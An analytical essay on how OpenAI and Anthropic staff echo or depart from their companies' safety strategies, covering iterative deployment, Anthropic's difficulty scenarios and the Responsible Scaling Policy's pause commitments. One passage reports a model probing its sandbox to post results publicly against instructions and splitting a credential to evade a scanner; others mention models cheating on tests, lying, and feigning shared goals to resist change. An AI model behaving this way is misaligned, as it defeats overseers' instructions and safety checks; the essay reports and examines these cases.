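He may have influenced the company's authors, or he and they may have picked up the same language at work. "Defense in depth" is weak evidence either way, because engineers and security specialists have used the phrase for decades. OpenAI compared its layered approach to those in aerospace and nuclear power. "AGI moment" is a little more distinctive. Anyone who compared the two texts without checking the dates would probably conclude that an employee was repeating his employer.

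### The argument over GPT-2

In the March 2025 post, OpenAI also described how it had come to believe in iterative deployment. It said it used to imagine AGI arriving all at once, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a company could prepare only by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2, the language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use. It now saw AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

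OpenAI presented this as its new view, but Altman had written much the same thing in 2023. He had also written that the final stages might go very quickly and that developers might have to slow down together, but OpenAI repeated neither point in 2025. It did acknowledge that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable, in which case it might test the model in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed. These measures limit what a company releases without requiring it to build more slowly.

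Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2 and disputed the company's account of that period. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment in a post on X and said it foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage wrote that none of this was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

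Brundage is right that OpenAI released the model in stages. According to Nolan, OpenAI first gave some news outlets limited access to a demo, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. OpenAI's motive is harder to settle. Brundage was there, but he was also defending a decision he had helped to make, and other people involved may have been thinking about a sudden AGI. Altman's 2026 principles partly support both accounts, since he called the worry misplaced but traced iterative deployment back to it.

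OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because nobody knew what the model would do in the wrong hands, and OpenAI wanted to find out while it could still turn the model off. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the caution looks silly now, but thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls that judgment hindsight.

He also quotes a harsher version of OpenAI's passage, which includes the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The version on OpenAI's website says "outsized caution" and presents it as a source of "safety lessons". Nolan quoted the milder wording on 7 March, so OpenAI had probably softened the passage within days of publication. It is unknown whether Brundage's complaint contributed to the change.

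Brundage worried more about how OpenAI would use the GPT-2 story. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are alarmists unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". OpenAI wrote in the same post that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, which is evidence against his reading, and Brundage praised most of the post. But OpenAI's only example of too much caution was GPT-2, and it gave no example of too little.

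Outside critics went further. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone had fully dealt with them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a narrower objection that is harder to answer. He said that learning from each release works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last.

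Neither Nolan nor The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports a reply from anyone still working at OpenAI, and the company didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. The employees' silence is weak evidence of agreement, because they had little to gain from publicly contradicting either the company or a former colleague, and any argument may have taken place in private. Brundage wrote that if he still worked there, he would be asking why the post had been written that way. Barak's January post is the closest thing to a current employee's view. It shows that at least one researcher agreed with OpenAI about the future, but not whether he agreed about 2019.

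### The pause that OpenAI reported in July 2026

OpenAI next used the argument to explain why it had withdrawn a model from its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had allowed only limited, monitored use of it inside the company.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the scanner never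 detected the whole credential.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows an entire session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published the post, and concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

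The episode supports the first two steps of Altman's argument, because OpenAI's tests had failed to predict how the model would behave and the company found out by using it. It doesn't bear on the third step, because society can't adapt to a model that only a few OpenAI employees can use. "Deployment" here meant use by those employees, which is much more cautious than the earlier meaning of giving a product to the public. Someone could therefore agree with everything in the July post and still oppose the next public release.

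This episode also makes Trager's objection look stronger. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one kept looking for a way out. OpenAI's years of experience with those earlier models had not prepared it for this behavior, though the company had warned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The policy is also hard to prove wrong, because even a release that goes badly can be said to have taught the company something. A fairer test would be whether the company learns the lesson before anyone outside it is affected. By that standard, the GitHub incident was a small failure. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, since the method was only a better way to train a small language model.

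That September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, restated several parts of the argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI treats safety, security, alignment and capability as requirements, wants to "progress them together", and has always believed this. His wording is close to Altman's in 2023, but it is too ordinary to count as a shared phrase, so the similarity is better described as a shared argument.

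He also said that people at OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". That supports the company's account of how its thinking changed, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Brundage over whether the old expectation explains what happened with GPT-2.

Brockman best restated Altman's claim that early release gives people time to prepare when he applied it to cybersecurity, a danger the 2023 post never mentions. OpenAI's newest models are good at hacking, and he argued that defenders who get them early can repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. He thought the instinct to restrict access to such models had left defenders with less time.

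Because Brockman helped found and run the company, none of this shows that the post influenced him. His memory of the ChatGPT launch suggests that Altman's argument was not the main reason for it. Brockman said he had wanted the computing infrastructure tested and working before GPT-4 arrived. OpenAI would still learn by releasing a weaker system first, but it would learn about servers and login pages. Brockman may have had other reasons he didn't mention, and Altman may have had different ones.

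The interviewer also described OpenAI's philosophy as getting things out into the world and reacting to what happens. This is not another example of Brockman echoing OpenAI's published strategy, because the words were the interviewer's and Brockman was answering a question about how OpenAI is organized.

Near the end of the interview, Brockman turned to the need to slow down, a part of the 2023 argument that was missing from the Energy Department slides and the March 2025 post. He talked about "pacing", a word that many people in the industry were using by then, and said that safety, security and alignment were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". Altman had described slowing down as a future need in 2023, but Brockman was describing limits that he thought OpenAI was already running into.

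In March 2025 thezvi had argued that iterative deployment is a good policy only if it also helps a company decide when to stop. OpenAI did use it that way with its long-running model, cutting off access after seeing what the model was doing. That was a fairly easy case, because few people were using the model and no customers were paying for it. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI has standards for safety, security, alignment and capability, but he didn't explain what would happen if a commercially important model failed one of them.

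## Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" and its range of scenarios

In March 2023, Anthropic published "Core Views on AI Safety," which argued for building AI models so that safety researchers could learn by studying them. Altman's post the month before had argued for releasing models so that society could learn by using them. "Core Views" also described three possible futures and what Anthropic would do in each. These scenarios gave its staff a vocabulary for discussing how hard safety will be, though some were already discussing it in similar terms.

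### Why a worried company builds AI

The argument begins with computing power. Anthropic wrote that in the mid-2010s some of its staff had noticed that the computation going into the largest models was growing tenfold every year. In 2019 several of its future founders developed "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve with more computation and data. GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Anthropic expected roughly another thousandfold increase over the five years after 2023. Many of its staff felt that such an increase would be enough for human-level performance at most tasks.

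Anthropic admitted that its picture of rapid AI progress was partly intuition. It thought the publicly available facts supported a better than 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years. People at the company tended to think the whole picture was more likely right than wrong, but Anthropic conceded that working on AI might have biased them.

Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to make very capable AI systems behave well. People may struggle to check the work of a system more capable than they are, it said, just as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress could also disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries, and set off races in which companies or governments use systems they can't trust.

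Anthropic then argued that safety researchers need the strongest models, for four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.
- Researchers need to see how each method holds up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it.

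Ordinary customer access isn't enough for this safety research, because researchers have to look inside the models and retrain them. Anthropic concluded that people who care about safety need a company that trains frontier models itself. It called this a balancing act, because the research could speed up the technology that worried the company.

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Because safety research needs frontier models, some safety researchers must work inside a company that trains them, but they could do that at OpenAI, as Anthropic's founders once had. Anthropic also needed to show that existing companies would not put safety first. It wrote that the work required an institution that could "prioritize safety", but did not explain why existing companies couldn't be that institution.

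Some of Anthropic's own research didn't need frontier models either. The company planned to study deception by training deceptive behavior into models too weak to do harm. Its progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had come from vision models and small language models. Anthropic could reply that researchers must eventually repeat such work on strong models before relying on the results. That is fair, but weaker than the claim that the research can't be done without strong models.

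### The scenarios and the portfolio

Anthropic wrote that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power | Bring forward the benefits of AI, reduce near-term harms and perhaps help policymakers |
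| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused science and engineering can prevent it | Identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or choose its values | Collect evidence of this, raise the alarm and help the world prevent such systems |

The "existing techniques" include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to get better ratings. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of those human ratings with an AI model's judgments, based on a written list of principles.

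Anthropic also described some intermediate scenarios. In a "medium-easy" world, researchers could make a lot of progress by improving Constitutional AI and similar methods. In a "medium-hard" world, interpretability would be their best hope. In a "near-pessimistic" world, safety might be achievable eventually, but everyone would have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

Anthropic proposed a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios, though not equally. Suppose each scenario has a one-in-three chance, and a research programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in the intermediate scenario and by one point in each of the others. About 91 percent of the programme's benefit (20/22) then comes from the intermediate scenario. Anthropic aimed its work mainly at that scenario because it expected research to make the most difference there.

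The portfolio has two main parts. "Alignment capabilities" work develops better ways to train models, and "alignment science" tests whether the training worked. If safety is easy, the training methods may be Anthropic's most valuable research. The tests matter more the harder safety is, and if it is nearly impossible, they would supply the evidence for halting development.

The easiest and hardest scenarios can look the same. A future model that passes every honesty test anyone can devise may be honest, or it may have recognised the tests and behaved honestly only to pass them. Anthropic thought distinguishing these cases would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which involves reverse-engineering models, and nearly impossible without it. It called its investment in this work "a big, risky bet", and said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had good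 evidence otherwise.

An Anthropic employee shared the text in a forum post, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, and wrote of being "really excited that we're sharing more of our thinking publicly". A reader pointed out in a summary below the post that the company gives no probabilities for the three scenarios.

"Core Views on AI Safety" doesn't assign probabilities to its three scenarios, so the scheme is hard to disprove and very easy to agree with. Both cheerful and terrified employees could accept it. If an employee says only that nobody knows how hard safety will be, that is weak evidence that they are repeating the document. It would be better evidence if they described the same three scenarios, or drew the same conclusions about what the company should do in each.

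### What staff were saying before March 2023

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, published *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* in January 2023 and stressed that the views were his own. He didn't think there was enough evidence to predict how hard future safety problems would be. He wrote that they might be as difficult as the steam engine, getting useful energy from nuclear fusion or finding a mathematical proof, "or perhaps more difficult still".

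The essay was less optimistic than its title. In the comments, he wrote that he found a 10 percent chance of "doom" less credible than a 90 percent chance. He used "doom" to mean AI taking all power away from humans before the end of the century. Anthropic published no comparable figure in March.

A job candidate gave a second account of the company's thinking that February in *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*. The candidate, who was considering a role on Anthropic's operations team, talked to people inside and outside the company and tried to report their reasoning neutrally. Because the account paraphrases them, it can show that staff shared the company's arguments but not that they used its wording.

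| Subject | Hatfield-Dodds, January | As told to the candidate, February | Company text, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why build near-frontier models | Many safety techniques work only at large scale | Nobody can solve alignment separately from building AGI | Some dangers and some safety methods appear only in large models |
| How to learn | Experiments on real models | Experiments, because no adequate theory exists | Experiments, with theory in support |
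| How hard safety is | From a steam engine to a mathematical proof, or harder | No estimate | From very easy to impossible, in three scenarios |
| When to change course | Stop training unless there is a strong case that the model is safe | Stop keeping pace with rivals if the strategy no longer seems good | Help halt or prevent development if safety looks unachievable |
| Other companies | They would probably agree to pause if one of them found something frightening | OpenAI was already going as fast as it could | Competition could lead companies to use untrustworthy systems |

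So the main argument was circulating among Anthropic's staff before the company published it, and an employee who repeated it in April 2023 may have known it for years. But it didn't necessarily originate with staff. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that Anthropic would be posting more about itself that year, and he may have seen a draft of "Core Views on AI Safety".

The three scenarios are easier to trace because neither of the earlier posts contains them. The steam engine comparison is a clue in the other direction, since Hatfield-Dodds used it in January and Anthropic didn't use it in March.

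His post also contains direct evidence of selection, the explanation that people join a company because they already agree with it. He wrote that if he had been any less concerned about extinction from AI, he would have finished his PhD before moving from Australia to San Francisco to work at Anthropic. He had also shut down a start-up. He took the job because he feared AI, so the job can't have been the original source of that fear. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* says this is probably common, and reports hearing from staff that the company tried hard to hire people who took the risks seriously.

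### How staff used the scenarios afterwards

Later in 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a chart of how hard alignment might be. It has five labelled levels, according to *How hard a problem is alignment* (March 2026). "Trivial" and "steam engine" are at the easy end, and the harder levels include the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

Olah kept the company's range from easy to impossible and divided it more finely, so his chart belongs among the shared categories. But he may have taken the labels from his colleagues, since two people at a small company probably wouldn't have independently compared AI safety to a steam engine within a year. Hatfield-Dodds published the comparison first, though either of them could have used it first at work.

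People outside Anthropic use the chart too. *How hard a problem is alignment* calls it well known and interprets the Apollo label as a budget. The Apollo programme cost about $200 billion in today's money, which the author thought affordable if it would make superintelligence safe. So someone who calls alignment an Apollo-sized problem may not have learned the comparison at Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, followed Olah's chart especially closely in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for colleagues and published in November 2025. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned. He wrote that if developers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect, the problem would be at the chart's "trivial" or "steam engine" level of difficulty. But he thought the "Apollo" level was still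 very possible, and he was somewhat sceptical that the problem was as hard as "P versus NP". He described his view as close to the one marked "Anthropic" on the chart.

Hubinger's case shows shared categories unusually clearly, because he says which company position he is comparing his own with. But he gave his own reasons for his view, and some of them predate the company. He worried most about training AI to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a business. An AI system rewarded for long-term profit has reasons to gather money and influence and to resist anyone who might change its goals, so it might pretend to share its developers' aims until they release it. Hubinger and his co-authors had written about this danger in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's 2023 warning about models that play along with tests may have drawn on work like his.

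He also supplied some of the numbers that the company had left out. Early in 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three problems would be catastrophic:

- 5 to 10 percent for misalignment that arises when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text
- 10 to 15 percent for harmful "personas" that later training accidentally brings out
- 20 to 25 percent for misalignment that comes from training on long real-world tasks

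By late 2025 he had cut the estimate for text prediction to between 1 and 5 percent, because much larger models had not developed the problem. He remained most worried about training on long tasks, and was not much reassured by models' good behaviour so far because, he said, developers had not yet done much of that training.

Hubinger's remedies differ more from the company's. Anthropic had said that in a pessimistic scenario it would collect evidence to help stop dangerous AI. Hubinger also wanted evidence that the hard problems are real, but his stated purpose was to convince the world to invest in solving them. He listed nine areas of work, including interpretability and using AI to do safety research, but did not list a halt. He may have left it out only because he was writing about research. Still, his plan fits the intermediate scenario much better than the pessimistic one.

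Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, considered success even more likely. His January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, was subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He recalled that it had not been obvious whether developers could keep language models aligned as they greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. Early models with a lot of this training had behaved worryingly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot".

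If alignment increasingly looks solvable, Anthropic's pessimistic scenario looks less likely. But Leike says he was already optimistic when he wrote about the subject in 2022, while he worked at OpenAI and before Anthropic published its scenarios. His post at most shares an argument with Anthropic's statement, and his optimism did not come from his new employer.

Hubinger had thanked Leike for discussing his essay two months earlier, so they probably knew each other's reasoning well. They could still emphasise different things without contradicting the company, because it had never said which scenario was most likely.

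In a plan he published in 2024, the head of another Anthropic safety research group replaced the three scenarios with three stages of AI capability. The first is the period before AI can do all the jobs people do remotely, the second is when AI is at about that level, and the third is when it is far beyond it. He assumed that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems grow stronger, which leaves little room for the optimistic scenario. He kept part of the pessimistic one, because he wanted the company to be ready to cancel major releases if safety proved extremely difficult. He had permission to share the plan, but he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of its major points.

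Some outsiders think Anthropic is more confident than its official text suggests. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* lists views its author attributes to the company, starting with the idea that aligning superintelligence is "probably not that hard to navigate". Leike's post gives this reading some support. Hubinger's post is evidence against it, particularly because he first wrote it for an internal audience and had no need to reassure the public.

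### The missing discussion of incentives

A scale of technical difficulty leaves out whether companies will do the work, and a company could skip even an easy safety measure to release a product sooner. Hubinger wrote that he didn't expect Anthropic to fail if alignment was only as hard as the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026) disputes this, arguing that governments and AI developers are not taking extinction seriously enough.

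Andy Matuschak had made a similar complaint almost three years earlier in *Anthropic*, his public notes on the 2023 text. He found the text "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk because it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that founders, investors and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed AI up, and that if Anthropic claimed it would resist, it needed to explain how. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other AI companies and why they would pay attention to its safety research.

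In "Core Views on AI Safety," Anthropic acknowledged that its research might accelerate dangerous technology, and wrote that this concern influenced its governance and hiring. It also planned to make public commitments and allow outside evaluation. But it didn't describe the financial pressures on the company or on the people who would have to keep those commitments.

He slightly overstated the point about other companies. Anthropic did suggest that if safety research also makes models more valuable to customers, other developers will have a reason to invest in it, which is one way its work could spread. That suggestion doesn't address whether a new competitor would make everyone hurry.

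Matuschak also objected that Anthropic's account of the risks ignored "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more than technical failures. Anthropic had listed intentional misuse among the main risks in its optimistic scenario, but not as one of its two basic sources of danger, which were misaligned systems and social disruption. He also passed on a complaint that Anthropic had shown terrible judgment in trusting FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had backed it before going bankrupt. The past judgment of Anthropic's leaders is relevant if the plan depends on trusting them.

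Anthropic's staff don't seem to have replied to him directly. But some of them had answered much the same questions for the job candidate who wrote *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, two months before he last updated his notes. On incentives, they said that:

- the founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, and few people had left since
- the company had designed its legal structure to limit investors' influence
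- it chose new staff partly for their concern about AI risk
- employees could question a release or a publication, and others would take their doubts seriously

The candidate heard that competition from Anthropic would not change OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI already intended to move as fast as possible. Anthropic might even draw away investors and customers who would otherwise have funded OpenAI.

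These answers are more specific than anything on the subject in the company's text. An employee can tell a job candidate that a competitor was already racing, but a company may not want to publish that. Someone who read only the strategy statement would have missed most of what staff thought about this topic.

The answers also have problems. If Anthropic takes OpenAI's customers, OpenAI has less money but also more reason to hurry. A commenter objected to the description of the founders, because Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team only until 2018 and then directed its research while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to another comment, Anthropic later gave majority control of its board to a trust with no financial stake in the company. The trust helps with the board's incentives but not with those of founders and employees, which Matuschak had also asked about.

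Readers pressed the candidate on how seriously the company took employees' doubts. The candidate replied that the company had sometimes delayed a decision until it had addressed them, but that it was hard to tell whether this had changed the decision or only delayed it. The candidate had the impression that Anthropic would change its whole strategy if staff made credible arguments against advancing AI capabilities, but thought nobody had tested this yet.

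## What Anthropic said about advancing the frontier and about pausing

Some of Anthropic's early investors believed the company had promised never to advance the frontier of AI, though it had published no such promise. In 2023, it promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Employees strongly vouched for that promise, and the company withdrew it in February 2026.

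### The promise that nobody wrote down

In "Core Views on AI Safety", Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also resolved to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario, which suggested restraint.

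The sentence about publishing concerns research, and "generally" allows exceptions. The history of Claude describes one past decision. Neither commits Anthropic to never being the first to release a stronger model, though a reader could easily infer that. In the same text, Anthropic also warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on models far behind the frontier.

Several people remember Amodei going further in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to him that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier, and said so in a statement that is no longer online. The writer Gwern Branwen then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its research, but would release only second-best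 models and wait for a competitor to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression.

These accounts rest on memory alone. Branwen mentioned a dispute on OpenAI's board that became public in November 2023, so he was writing at least a year after the conversation. He also said his impression matched the one "everyone else seems to have", so other people's accounts may have coloured his own. He pointed out that Anthropic's first two Claude models had fitted the policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, but a company that tried and failed to overtake OpenAI would have looked the same. Still, Amodei probably said something close to what these people remember, because several of them are unlikely to have misunderstood him in the same direction.

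Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and presented it as an advance on the frontier. Amodei could have changed his mind in the roughly 16 months since Branwen's conversation, but the company didn't announce a change of policy. When a critic later raised Moskovitz's belief at a social event, employees replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment and was at most a priority at the time. The critic reported this reply from memory too, and only as "something like" what they said.

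The blogger thezvi had shared the investors' impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted in April 2026, he accepts that perhaps nobody strictly promised anything and that people may have exaggerated the story as they repeated it. He still blames the company because he thinks it should have known that people were choosing jobs based on that belief, and he saw no sign that anyone had corrected them. The complaint is fair even if Amodei never used the word "promise".

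Evan Hubinger's reply is more useful than the others because he wrote it in March 2024, the month Claude 3 came out. He described an older strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. He acknowledged that Anthropic had replaced it with a plan to "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP", its Responsible Scaling Policy, but he did not accept that anyone had broken a promise.

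Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembers many Anthropic employees telling him in person that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it, whatever vague things anyone had said about capabilities. He wrote this in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy, which the company adopted in September 2023, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

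Under the policy, if a model passed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to hold the model back or stop training until they were. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 but left the higher levels largely undefined.

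The promise had exceptions, and it weakened over time. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause, but it dropped this from later versions without announcing the change. It had also written that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. But version 2, as thezvi quotes it, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation.

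Outsiders read the policy differently. One person shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, writing "Yay Anthropic for making good commitments". A reader later objected, in a comment on the LessWrong version, that the policy did not strictly require pausing and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly, at least to people who work on AI safety.

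Employees tended to stress how firm the RSP was. Habryka says they told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He also recalls employees saying that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Most of the evidence here is also people's recollection, but one exchange is in writing. Someone had questioned whether the RSP made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that it contained a commitment to develop conditions that would "halt scaling after ASL-3", called this "the basic substance of the RSP" and complained about "exceedingly lazy takes". His colleague Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked the comment "agree". Hubinger seems to have meant what he wrote, because he also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would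 force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and thezvi reported in April 2026 that it stood at about zero.

Hubinger had described the text accurately. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It removed that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the removal only in the change log of the next version. An employee who repeated Hubinger's argument in 2025 would therefore have been relying on a promise that was no longer in the RSP. A spokesperson later said that the RSP did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is true, but the original promise also covered more detailed warning tests.

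### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans when it comes to the most capable systems. For AI that could do the work of large research teams, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and publish what it finds. It does not guarantee that these measures would make such a system safe.

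Two new kinds of document took over much of the old promise's role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which kept the same main parts.

Anthropic no longer has to pause, though it still can. The blog post *Anthropic drops safety pledge* (2026) summarises the new promise as matching industry standards. That is slightly unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk from the most advanced systems, though it could abandon an expectation much more easily than a commitment.

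In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
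- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. *Anthropic drops safety pledge* quotes him telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### How staff explained it

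Karnofsky published his post on the same day as the new policy and stressed that the views were his own. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the change the next month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, he led the development of the new version, so in the post he is partly commenting on his own work.

Karnofsky agreed with the company that ambiguous tests were a problem, which he called a "grey zone". Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused in those conditions would seem to be raising a false alarm, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way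 to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much.

Karnofsky's history of the policy differed from the company's, though. The company described a plan that had partly failed because the science and the politics had not developed as it hoped. Karnofsky wrote that the failure of regulation was old news and that the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. He didn't think unilateral commitments to pause had ever been a good idea. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea behind such policies, and METR's introduction to them already suggested an escape clause in case rivals rushed ahead. In a footnote he acknowledged that people had "different stories of 'what changed'" and said he believed both his account and the leadership's were honest.

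Anthropic and Karnofsky also disagreed about the cause of the problem, though they supported the same remedy. Anthropic wrote in the policy that a "collective action problem" had driven the change. In such a problem, every company would prefer that they all slow down, but none can risk going first. Karnofsky wrote that he did not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an agreement among the companies would be much harder to reach, since some of them wouldn't want one.

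He also admitted feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models had not crossed one of the next thresholds, because declaring that they had would have obliged the company to slow down or pause. The announcement does not mention this pressure. His admission is believable partly because it makes the company look bad. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

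A commenter drew the opposite lesson from the admission. She argued that if the prospect of a pause distorts a company's judgment about risk, we should doubt that the company can govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release something dangerous. Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that feeling it was not a failure of governance. On her second point, he said only that stricter commitments are not always safer.

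Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky stands to become extremely rich through his marriage when Anthropic goes public. That is a reason to read him critically, but he was already defending escape clauses in 2023, before he worked at the company.

Hubinger's explanation was different again. He wrote that the case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into law, that this was now extremely unlikely, and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. So he gave the lack of regulation as the main reason, although Karnofsky had just written that it wasn't.

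Hubinger denied that his earlier comment had been wrong. He said he had been answering a claim that the RSP didn't specify when Anthropic would pause, and at the time it did. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which a user asks whether LessWrong might share private messages. He points indignantly to a privacy policy that forbids it, then a week later changes the policy and shares them. Hubinger's defence fails because the original question was about when Anthropic would "actually" pause, not just the policy's wording, and he had given a doubter far more confidence about that than the policy could support.

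Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in complaints like Habryka's. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and he couldn't recall hearing such promises in his year at the company.

Drake Thomas, another employee, thought version 3.0 was better than version 2.2 but felt people should grieve for the spirit of the original, according to thezvi. He also understood why people were angry, because the first version had set a higher bar for changing the commitments than Anthropic later applied. Karnofsky had noticed the same sadness in others but wrote that he did not share it and was "affirmatively excited".

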